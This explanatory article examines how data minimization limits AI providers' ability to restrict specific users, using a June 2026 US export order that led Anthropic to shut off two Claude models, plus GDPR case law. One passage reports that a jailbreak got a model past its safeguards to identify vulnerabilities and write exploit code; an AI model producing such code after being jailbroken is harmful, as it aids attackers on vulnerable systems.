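# Data minimization and the ability to restrict specific users of AI systems

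## What is data minimization, and why does it affect who can be restricted?

Data minimization is the principle that an organization should collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) makes this law by requiring personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organizations to identify the minimum data they need for their purpose and hold only that. The principle is attractive because nobody can leak, sell or subpoena a record that does not exist.

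Data minimization is particularly difficult for companies that offer AI models over the internet, because they sometimes need to cut off some users but not others. They may need to block one person who keeps asking for help with malware, everyone in a sanctioned country, everyone under 18, or everyone who has not passed a review. A limit that applies only to some users is called a targeted restriction. To apply one, a provider needs a signal, meaning any information that distinguishes some users from others, such as a country, an account number, or the verdict of a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories like harmless and suspicious). A provider with few signals may protect its users' privacy very well but be unable to restrict the right people without also restricting many others. Fortune (2026) reported an extreme case in June 2026, when a US order about foreign nationals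 led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models for everyone.

Data minimization means holding the amount of data a purpose requires, so an organization can hold too little as well as too much. The ICO points out that when data about people is too incomplete for its purpose, they have a right to have it completed. If keeping a dangerous feature away from certain users is a legitimate purpose, then minimization allows the data necessary for doing so, subject to the other conditions of privacy law. Most of the disagreement is about which data is necessary.

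### What providers hold, and whom they can act on

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, collects most of the kinds of data relevant here. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) covers names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information, prompts and uploaded files, IP addresses (the network addresses that requests come from), device identifiers, approximate location, and anything a person submits to verify their identity or age. To verify identity, OpenAI asks for a physical government ID and may also request a selfie. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* announced a similar category, "Verification Data", for consumer accounts from July 8, 2026. It can include templates of facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Providers also generate their own data about users, mainly the results of classifiers they run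 on conversations.

| Kind of data | Typical contents | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | Name, email address, date of birth | One account from another; declared age groups |
| Payment records | Card details, transaction history | Paying users from others; billing countries |
| IP address | Network address of each request | Approximate locations |
| Device data | Device type, operating system, identifiers | One device from another, even across accounts |
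| Conversation content | Prompts, files, responses | People who ask for different things |
| Classifier results | Labels or scores for a piece of content | Flagged users from unflagged ones |
| Identity documents | Government ID, selfie, face template | Legal identities, ages, sometimes nationalities |

This inventory fits people who have an account with the provider, but many users don't. When a company builds an app on a provider's model, it passes its users' requests to the provider through an API (a programming interface). The provider sees the company's account and not the person typing, who is called the end user. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) noted in *Deployment corrections* that users of such apps might be harder to identify, and that reaching them could require identity checks and data-sharing between companies.

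The same paper lists what a provider can do once a model is in use, from blocking particular users, through rate limits, filters and bans on certain applications, to withdrawing the model altogether. O'Brien and colleagues wanted providers to have narrow measures because a shutdown is more likely to break products that customers have built, which in some industries could lead to deaths.

A provider can act at levels ranging from a single request to all users. At the narrowest level, OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs extra checks, and drop the request if the checks fail. OpenAI can also block one end user by a code that the app company supplies (a safety identifier). The next level is one account, followed by a customer organization or one of its projects or API keys, which *Beyond Training* (2026) lists as the units of access control. A provider can also act on a whole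 country or on a level of trust. Trust may depend on very little data. For example, *Beyond Training* describes OpenAI usage tiers that depend on how much a customer has paid, with thresholds from $5 to $1,000. By contrast, the Trusted Access for Cyber program in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* requires a review, and approval extends only to particular people or services, projects and models.

### Why coarse signals force broad restrictions

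Suppose a provider has a few signals about each user. If two users have the same value on every signal, any rule the provider writes will treat them alike. The signals therefore sort users into groups, and the provider can restrict a whole group or leave it alone, but it cannot single out particular users within it.

Now let group i contain nᵢ users, of whom tᵢ are targets of the measure. To reach every targeted person, the provider must restrict every group that contains at least one. The smallest number of people it can block is

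B = the sum of nᵢ over all groups with tᵢ > 0

and the number it blocks needlessly is the sum of (nᵢ − tᵢ) over the same groups. That second sum is zero only if each group consists entirely of targets or entirely of other people. A new signal can split groups and never merges them, so better information either reduces the needless blocking or leaves it where it was.

The formula can overstate how precisely a provider can restrict users, because it assumes that the provider knows which groups contain a target. An account number puts every user in a group of one. But if an order concerns nationality and the provider has no data that reveals it, any user may be a foreign national, and a provider that must miss nobody has to block everyone. A signal helps only if it carries information about the attribute being restricted. One reliable yes-or-no answer about that attribute can be enough, even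 when ten years of conversations would be useless. This is the main reason to think that data minimization and targeted restriction conflict less than they appear to.

Under OpenAI's rules, its response to suspected hacking depends on whether it can tell an app's users apart. If the app company doesn't send a separate code for each end user, the entire organization can lose access because of suspicious traffic. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings.

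Before an incident occurs, the provider must also have the signals it will use to tell users apart. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose model is used in a destabilization campaign and in a global operation to steal chip designs, run by thieves nobody has yet identified. The company cuts the number of prompts per hour for all customers except those on an allowlist of users it approved in advance, such as emergency services. Without the allowlist, the limit would have applied to emergency services too.

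### Over-blocking and under-blocking

Over-blocking means restricting people whom a measure does not target, and under-blocking means missing people whom it does. The terms are familiar from web filters in schools and libraries, where *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* applies them to content. For users, let N be the number of users, T the number of targets, B the number of people blocked, and H the number of targets among the blocked. Then:

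over-blocking rate = (B − H) / (N − T)

under-blocking rate = (T − H) / T

The over-blocking rate is the share of non-targets who lose access. It can be very different from the share of blocked people who are non-targets.

In a hypothetical case, a provider has 1,000 users with US IP addresses, 100 of them foreign nationals, and is ordered to exclude every foreign national. The provider can't tell from IP addresses alone which users are foreign nationals, so it can only block all 1,000 or none. To comply, it has to block them all, including the 900 the order doesn't cover, which makes the under-blocking rate 0% and the over-blocking rate 100% (900/900). If it blocks no one, the under-blocking rate is 100% and the over-blocking rate is 0%.

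A reliable yes-or-no answer about each user's nationality would let the provider block exactly 100 people without needing anyone's name or passport number. Partial information also helps. If 600 of the 900 US nationals had already proved their status, the provider would block the remaining 400 users, including 300 US nationals, and the over-blocking rate would fall to 300/900, or 33%.

When abuse is rare, even a very good classifier can flag mostly innocent users. For example, if 100 of 1,000,000 users are abusers, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 99 abusers and about 1,000 other people. Only 9% of the flagged users are abusers, because even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms when it applies to 999,900 people.

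In both examples, about one in ten blocked people is a target. But blocking on IP data affects every non-target, while blocking on the classifier affects one in a thousand. A provider that reported only the share of blocked people who are targets, or only the share of non-targets who are blocked, could make either method look fine or terrible.

The classifier also misses one abuser among nearly 999,000 unflagged users. To block that person using this signal alone, a provider would have to block all one million users. Any sensible provider therefore accepts some under-blocking of abusers. An order to exclude every member of a class of people may not allow any under-blocking, and this difference matters at least as much as the quality of the signals.

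Reviewing the flagged users a second time can make the list much more accurate. If a reviewer confirms 95% of the real abusers and clears 95% of the others, about 94 abusers and 50 other people remain on the list, and the share of abusers rises from 9% to 65%. Easy appeals and quick corrections, which *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* recommends for filters, reduce the harm from the remaining errors. But a reviewer can check a flagged user only if the provider has kept something to review.

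### Not collecting, not keeping and not reading

When a company says it does not have its users' data, it may mean that it never collected the data, has deleted it, or holds it in a form it cannot read. These cases have quite different consequences for targeting specific users.

A provider that never asks about nationality cannot write a rule about nationality unless it starts asking. A provider that receives data and then deletes them can still make decisions on the spot, but it can no longer compare today's request with last week's or have a reviewer check whether a flag was right. If the provider instead keeps a record that its staff cannot read, automated checks may still be able to compare requests over time, but its staff cannot review the flags against the record.

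The European Union's regulation also distinguishes data minimization, which governs how much data an organization processes, from storage limitation, which governs how long the data may stay in a form that identifies people. Another principle covers protection against unauthorized access.

Zero data retention (ZDR), which AI providers offer to some business customers, limits what the provider keeps. The provider still has to collect each prompt so that the model can answer it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes two ZDR arrangements. Under the older one, Anthropic stores no prompts or responses at rest after it returns the answer. It can still classify them, and it keeps the classifier results to enforce its usage policy. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain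 prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. Under ZDR, it leaves customer content out of those logs, except that it retains images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits a provider's ability to target users less than the name implies, because the provider still knows which organization is its customer. Under ZDR, OpenAI can still suspend a single end user's code or a whole organization, and it also blocks individual suspicious requests. OpenAI does not explain why it adds this measure for ZDR customers, but a provider that cannot review a conversation later has more reason to act when the request arrives. One technical rule does reduce the information a provider receives. Anthropic refuses calls made directly from web browsers for organizations with ZDR, so a web app has to send requests from its own server, and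 Anthropic sees the server's IP address instead of the user's.

ZDR removes the history of what people wrote. That loss is serious if Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* is right that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, since the announcement promotes its own solution. But it also took on a commercial cost by requiring 30-day retention for its strongest models, which many customers in regulated industries found hard to accept.

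Both companies now offer arrangements that keep a record their own staff ordinarily do not read. OpenAI can keep a customer's content in encrypted logs and exclude it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers hold the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while automated systems look for misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic also calls this a form of ZDR, though the data persist for a rolling period. Its documentation explains that "not stored" here means "not stored by Anthropic".

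## Why did a June 2026 order about foreign nationals cut off every user?

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. Lawyers and journalists soon attributed the shutdown to Anthropic not knowing which of its users were foreign nationals, and Anthropic later gave much the same explanation. That explanation accounts fairly well for the first night, but nationality records would have preserved access for fewer people than it suggests, and ordinary nationality records would have been the wrong kind to keep.

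### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

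Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5 (a way around its safeguards). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the problem during a June 11 call about something else with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It later found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code.

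The government first demanded that Anthropic take both models down, regardless of users' nationality. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said that officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. An administration official said that colleagues had already spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the newer model. Anthropic kept both models running. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

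Some later accounts conflate these events. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), for example, states that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the export order. In Axios' timeline, the 90-minute deadline applied to the earlier demand for a complete withdrawal. The export order took effect immediately, and Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours to carry out the shutdown.

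Anthropic described the order as covering any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, but the order's wording was broader. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which required a license before Anthropic provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Read literally, that includes a US citizen on holiday in Portugal. To keep serving someone, Anthropic had to know that the person was not a foreign person and was in the United States.

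Commerce eased the order for some users of Mythos 5 on June 26 and withdrew it on June 30. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1.

### Deemed exports and "is informed" letters

Under the deemed export rule, a company can export technology without anything leaving the country. If it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who shows a controlled chip design to a visiting foreign colleague in California may need an export license. Blocking foreign IP addresses would not have been enough for Anthropic to comply.

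Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter. Most exporters work out from published rules whether they need a license. With an "is informed" letter, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. BIS had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

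The government can also issue "is informed" letters quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that, unlike license decisions, these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). A company that receives one therefore has no time to collect new signals.

Commerce's legal basis for the order was uncertain. People who use Fable 5 receive answers to their prompts but never the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Harvard Law Review essay finds it a weak reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, because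 engineers can also reconstruct source code from an ordinary program, yet the deemed export rule does not cover such programs.

The legal dispute determines whose nationality a provider has to know. Rozenshtein thought the government's framework was at least plausible on its face, but observed that a control on the weights alone would apply to Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, not to ordinary users. To comply with such an order, Anthropic would have needed information about some of its staff but none about its customers.

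The order also went well beyond the danger that Lutnick cited. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out. An order limited to users located in those countries would have changed little for anyone else. Lutnick instead extended it to every destination and every foreign person, which made the number of targets enormous regardless of what records Anthropic kept.

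### The argument that nationality records would have helped

In Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch*, the lawyer Marcus Burnside argues that Anthropic had to block everybody because it does not collect users' nationality and so could not block only the foreign nationals the order targeted. He attributes this to Anthropic's choice to make privacy a core principle of its design. If Anthropic had collected the information, he argues, the order's "blast radius" would have been "dramatically smaller".

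Burnside gives no source for his claims about Anthropic's records and its motive. He also gets a basic fact wrong when he writes that there was no written order. Still, the claim about the records has some support, which built up gradually.

On June 12 Anthropic wrote only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance", without mentioning nationality data. Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company felt it had no choice because of the order's scope. Three days later, Rozenshtein wrote that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, though he did not say how he knew. Herrera and Nolan made the same point on June 18, in an article for which Fortune spoke to more than half a dozen people involved. On June 30 Anthropic itself explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company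 had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Five US senators gave the same two causes in an August 3 letter to the administration, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published.

Most of these seemingly independent accounts probably go back to Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the order as impossible to follow narrowly. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarked in passing that shutting down access might also have served a political purpose. Anthropic's explanation is still believable, because the company had begun asking some users for identity documents only that spring, and one of its engineers said the checks applied to a small subset of users.

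Anthropic's version is also narrower than Burnside's. Anthropic said that it could not verify nationality reliably and in real time. That would be true even of a company that had asked all its users for their citizenship and stored the answers. Anthropic did not say that it lacked the information because it was protecting users' privacy, and companies also don't collect information when they have never needed it. Anthropic did keep Fable 5 users' conversations for 30 days, but conversations are a poor guide to immigration status.

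Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5 had 100 million users, 30 million of them in the United States, and that 27 million of those were not foreign persons. With perfect records of status and location, Anthropic could have kept the 27 million online, and the over-blocking rate would have fallen from 100% to zero. The other 73 million would still have lost access because the order covered them. In this example, Burnside's claim that the blast radius would have been "dramatically smaller" would be fair for Americans but would somewhat overstate the reduction worldwide.

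There is also reason to doubt that cutting off only foreign nationals would have satisfied the government. Officials had spent the day asking Anthropic to take the models down for everyone, and the jailbreak would have remained available to millions of people in the United States. Officials who regarded it as a serious threat might have looked for another way to get the models withdrawn. So even if better records had made the June 12 order less disruptive, they might not have kept Fable 5 online for long.

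### Who is a "foreign person"?

Anthropic and most journalists wrote of "foreign nationals", while Lutnick's letter used the legal term "foreign person". Compliance officers often treat the two as synonyms, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes, but the legal meaning is narrower than the everyday one. The Export Control Reform Act, in the copy hosted by CustomsMobile, excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain "protected" individuals from the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives the same exceptions and explains that protected persons include refugees and people with political asylum. Tourists, students and businesspeople from abroad are foreign persons unless an exception applies.

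A foreign passport therefore does not show whether its holder is a foreign person. Of two Nigerian citizens in Chicago, one with a green card and the other on a student visa, only the student is a foreign person. If Anthropic had stored each user's nationality, it would have grouped the two together and had to cut off both. A US passport is much more useful, because the definition excludes all US citizens, including those with a second nationality.

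The record that best fitted the order would have been a single yes-or-no answer about whether the user was a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person. It would also have been less intrusive than the nationality records Burnside had in mind. Anthropic did not need to know which country anyone came from, because the order applied to all foreign countries alike, and a "yes" would not have revealed whether someone was born in Ohio or had arrived as a refugee.

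The definition of a foreign person also covers organizations that are not incorporated in the United States, so a London firm's account might belong to a foreign person even when the employee using it is an American in Boston. For business accounts, Anthropic would also have needed to know where the company was incorporated.

### What each record would have allowed that evening

The kinds of records Anthropic could have held on June 12 all concern the user's status. Anthropic would therefore also have had to establish that the user was in the United States, and IP addresses indicate location only roughly.

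| Record | Users Anthropic might have kept online | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared citizenship | People who had declared US citizenship | Nobody had checked the answers, and honest green-card holders and refugees would have lost access |
| Self-declared US status (citizen, permanent resident or protected person) | Everyone who had answered yes | Nobody had checked the answers |
| Billing country | Paying users with US billing details | Foreign students and workers have US bank cards too, and free users have no billing record |
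| Checked driver's license | Nobody, on this evidence alone | Most states' licenses do not show citizenship |
| Checked US passport or green card | Each person who had supplied one | Few users had any reason to supply one |

The point about driver's licenses comes from Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*, which adds that foreigners on visas can get licenses too. Anthropic had announced its identity checks long before the order, though some people speculated that they were preparation for letting only Americans back in. The engineer who called the checks limited to a small subset of users also denied any connection with Fable or Mythos. Even a license on file for every user would have given the company names, faces and home addresses without showing which users were foreign nationals.

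Self-declared status comes closest to an easy solution. Anthropic could have filtered users by their stored answers within minutes, and it might have asked them the question that same evening. But anyone who wanted the model badly enough could lie. If one in a hundred of the 27 million "yes" answers in the example above were false, Anthropic would have given 270,000 foreign persons access without a license.

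That would have frightened the company's lawyers. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and civil liability under the export rules is generally strict, so the government can penalize a company for a violation it neither intended nor knew about. Commerce might have accepted an honest effort to screen users. But Anthropic had refused its officials a few hours earlier and had no assurance from them that Friday evening, so the only sure way to avoid a violation was to cut off every user.

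Checking passports and green cards would have lowered the error rate a lot, but only if Anthropic had kept the relevant result. Suppose a provider checks a passport to confirm that a customer is an adult, records "over 18" and deletes the image. This is sensible data minimization, but the provider can no longer tell whether the passport was American. To be ready for the June 12 order, it would have had to foresee the need and also record whether the passport was American. No earlier US order had restricted access to a particular AI model by nationality, so a provider would have struggled to justify collecting that information.

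The lack of real-time verification explains the initial cutoff better than the weeks that followed. The order allowed Anthropic to serve US citizens and permanent residents in the United States without a license. Over 18 days, it could have asked some users for passports or green cards and reopened Fable 5 to those who passed. Instead, it worked on getting the restriction lifted. Anthropic may have thought that a few weeks of document checks for some of one country's customers weren't worth the cost and bad publicity. A database of individual users also would not have removed every obstacle.

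### Customers' apps, cloud platforms and staff

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that compliance extended beyond direct logins to API calls, customers' internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes prompts to the models. A US company with one foreign engineer could cause a deemed export by leaving Fable 5 switched on in its coding software. To prevent this, Anthropic would have had to rely on each customer to check its own staff and users.

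Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms also sold access to Fable 5, so even a complete record of the people with Claude accounts would not have covered everyone who used the model. When the controls ended, Anthropic set a date for the model's return to its own products, but said only that it would re-enable the three clouds as quickly as possible. Access through the API and the clouds cannot explain the whole shutdown, however, because Anthropic could in principle have closed both and left its own chat app open to people whose status it knew.

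The order may also have restricted the work of the company's own employees, which was a bigger obstacle than identifying them, since US employers already have to examine documents showing that each new hire may work in the country. Axios reported that many foreign-born workers at the company needed access to the models. According to Mayer Brown, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could trigger license requirements under a broad reading of the order. If so, a service open only to Americans would also have needed a staff of Americans, permanent residents and protected persons, starting that night.

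### How the controls ended

Commerce first loosened the order for named organizations. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved entities and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms. Anthropic described the approved entities as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

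Limiting access to organizations vetted by Commerce was the only targeted restriction Anthropic put into practice during the episode. It required no new personal data, because Anthropic already knew which organizations were its customers. Once Commerce had vetted an organization, the nationality of the people working there no longer mattered. But everyone outside the listed organizations remained cut off, including millions of US citizens who had never been targets.

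On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

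For the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the technique in Amazon's report, which it blocks in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

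Fable 5 returned on July 1 to users around the world, including foreign nationals. The classifier acts on the content of a request, so Anthropic can run it without knowing a user's citizenship. The classifier also over-blocks. Anthropic acknowledged that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and these false alarms affect users regardless of nationality.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. If he did, nothing in the settlement would help the company tell which users are foreign persons.

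## What user data does privacy law let a provider collect for safety?

Privacy law in Europe and the United States lets a provider collect a lot of information for safety, especially about accounts it already has reason to suspect. It is much more restrictive about collecting a sensitive fact about everyone in case it proves useful. To be ready for an order like the one of June 2026, Anthropic would have had to ask users about their citizenship or immigration status before any law required it to know.

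### Purpose, amount and time

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers people in the EU regardless of nationality, and an American company that offers them a chatbot must follow it. The most relevant principles are in Article 5. Under purpose limitation, a company must choose a specific, legitimate purpose before it collects personal data, and it may not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. The purpose determines how much data the company may hold and for how long.

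A lot therefore depends on how the company describes its purpose. "Keeping the service safe" would justify collecting almost anything, which is why the GDPR requires the purpose to be specified and explicit. A much better description is "stopping people we have banned from opening new accounts", which justifies keeping something like a device identifier for each banned person but would hardly justify keeping years of their conversations.

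A company may sometimes reuse data for a new purpose. Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires it to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and safeguards such as encryption. A provider that collected card details for billing could probably use them to detect stolen cards. If it had collected passport scans to check that customers were adults, it would find it much harder to justify searching them for foreign nationals.

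The GDPR doesn't set a specific retention period for safety data. OpenAI chose to keep abuse monitoring logs for 30 days, and Anthropic chose to keep sessions flagged by its systems for two years. Each company must be able to show why it needs the data for that long. Thirty days is easy to justify if misuse tends to emerge over several sessions. Two years needs a stronger reason, though it helps that Anthropic applies this period only to flagged sessions.

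### Legal grounds for safety work

A company also needs one of the six legal grounds listed in Article 6. Two of them, public tasks and the protection of someone's life, rarely apply to a provider's routine work, although the second could cover an emergency such as a user threatening suicide.

Consent is a poor basis for catching abusers, who would refuse or withdraw it. The performance of a contract covers what the provider must do to deliver the service, such as processing a prompt to answer it. Abuse monitoring is hard to justify on this basis, because the model can answer without a log. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state.

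This leaves legitimate interests, the most natural ground for safety work. A company may process data when necessary for its own interests or someone else's, unless the rights and interests of the people concerned outweigh those interests. The GDPR's recitals, its explanatory preamble, give examples, which are reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*. Recital 47 covers processing that is "strictly necessary for the purposes of preventing fraud". Recital 49 covers protecting networks and information systems, including against unauthorized access, the spread of malicious code and denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to knock a system offline).

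These examples cover stolen accounts and attacks on the provider's own servers well, but not really a person who asks a model how to culture a dangerous pathogen, which is neither fraud nor an attack on a network. The list isn't complete, though, so a provider can argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing its product from helping to kill people, and a court would very likely agree.

A provider has a stronger legal justification for keeping records to enforce its own usage policy than for keeping them in case the police ask for them. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta could not, in principle, rely on an interest in sharing information with the police to prevent and prosecute crime, because that aim was unrelated to its commercial activity.

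### How strictly the Court of Justice reads "necessary"

SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, made every customer choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". An association called Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, which found no infringement. Mousse then took the case to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

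According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a press release about the judgment, processing personal data is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to performing that contract. Transporting a passenger by train doesn't require knowing their title, and SNCF Connect could address everyone in neutral terms, which the Court considered a workable and less intrusive solution.

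The company could not easily rely on legitimate interests either. That ground fails if the company did not tell customers about the interest when it collected the data, or if the processing goes beyond what is strictly necessary. It can also fail because customers' rights outweigh the company's interest, and on this point the Court of Justice of the European Union singled out the risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

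The judgment in *Mousse* also deals with night trains, where a railway may reserve carriages for passengers of one gender. The Court held that this could not justify asking all customers for their title, including those who travel by day. The same reasoning would apply to an AI provider with one especially dangerous model. If a fact about users matters only for that model, the provider should ask for it only when someone wants to use that model.

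Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought the other important case, against Facebook's owner Meta. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that minimization prevents a social network from combining and analyzing all the personal data it obtains to target advertisements, with no time limit and no distinction between kinds of data. This applies whether the network collected the data on its own platform or elsewhere. PPC Land's *CJEU limits Meta's data use for ads* points out that minimization applies whichever legal ground a company relies on, so a company with a valid ground can still break the law by collecting too much.

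A court would probably let a provider collect more data to stop malware than to sell advertisements, because stopping malware is a more important purpose. But there is no reason to think that safety would excuse a provider from limiting what types of data it keeps and for how long. A provider that kept every prompt, file and IP address forever for safety would have no such limits, while one that kept prompts for 30 days and classifier results for a year would have limits it could try to justify.

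### Faces and sensitive conversations

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of some kinds of data unless an exception applies. These include data about health, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions, and ethnic origin, as well as biometric data used to uniquely identify a person. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. A provider that wants to turn a selfie into a template of facial geometry, which Anthropic's new privacy policy provides for, will therefore usually need the user's explicit consent. For that consent to be freely given, the user should have another way to pass the check.

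A photograph becomes biometric data in this sense only when software measures the face in a way that allows the person to be identified. This part of Article 9 does not apply when an employee compares a selfie with a passport by eye, even though the provider holds the same two images it would use for a software comparison.

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, so an abuse monitoring log will inevitably contain sensitive data. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court also held that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items when it collects them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Taken literally, this makes it hard to keep full prompts for abuse monitoring without explicit consent or a specific law that permits it.

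Providers in Europe therefore have a strong reason to discard the text and keep only the classifier's label when the label is enough. Even then, a label such as "self-harm" may itself be health data.

### No general duty to find out who users are

The GDPR does not require companies to know their users' identities. Article 11 applies to controllers, the organizations that decide why and how to process personal data. A controller that does not need to identify people for its own purposes does not have to collect or keep extra information to identify them merely to comply with the GDPR. It can refuse a person's request for a copy of their data if it can show that it cannot tell which data is theirs, unless the person supplies the missing information.

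Article 11 gives a privacy-minded provider limited help. It relieves the provider only of duties under the GDPR, so the provider must still comply with a sanctions rule or an export order. It also does not stop companies from identifying people when they have a good reason and a legal ground for doing so.

The EU's Digital Services Act contains a similar provision for children. Article 28 requires online platforms accessible to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Under Article 28(3), this duty does not oblige a platform to process additional personal data to work out whether a user is a minor, so a platform can't claim that Article 28 required it to ask every user for a passport. But Article 28(3) does not ban age checks, and other laws may call for them.

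Article 28 may not apply to many AI services. It covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store their users' content and spread it to the public, as social networks do. A chatbot service that only offers private conversations may well fall outside this definition.

### May a provider record every user's nationality in case an order comes?

Suppose a provider adds a compulsory nationality question to its European sign-up form so that it can obey a future American order without cutting off every user. It would need a legal ground for collecting the answers, and its contract with the user would not provide one. Under *Mousse*, the provider would have to show that nationality is objectively indispensable to answering prompts, which it plainly isn't.

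A US order is not a "legal obligation" under Article 6 either, even after the provider receives it. Article 6(3) recognizes only obligations laid down by EU law or a member state's law, so Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not create one. An EU rule about nationality can. For example, the EU's sanctions on Russia forbid banks from accepting deposits above €100,000 from Russian nationals, with exceptions for those who also hold EU citizenship or a residence permit. A bank in Paris therefore needs to know its customers' nationality to meet its legal obligation under EU law.

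Legitimate interests would be the provider's best available legal basis. Continuing to serve the people whom an order allows it to serve is a proper aim, but it is a problem that no order is in force. In *TK v Asociaţia de Proprietari* (2019), a case about security cameras in a Romanian apartment building, the Court of Justice held that an interest must be present and effective when the data is processed, and not hypothetical. The residents did not have to prove that someone had already harmed them, but burglars had in fact been in the building.

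Before June 12, 2026, a provider that collected every user's nationality would have been preparing for a kind of order that had never been issued. Its case is stronger now because the US government has issued one, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back. A court might well accept that the provider's interest is now real enough.

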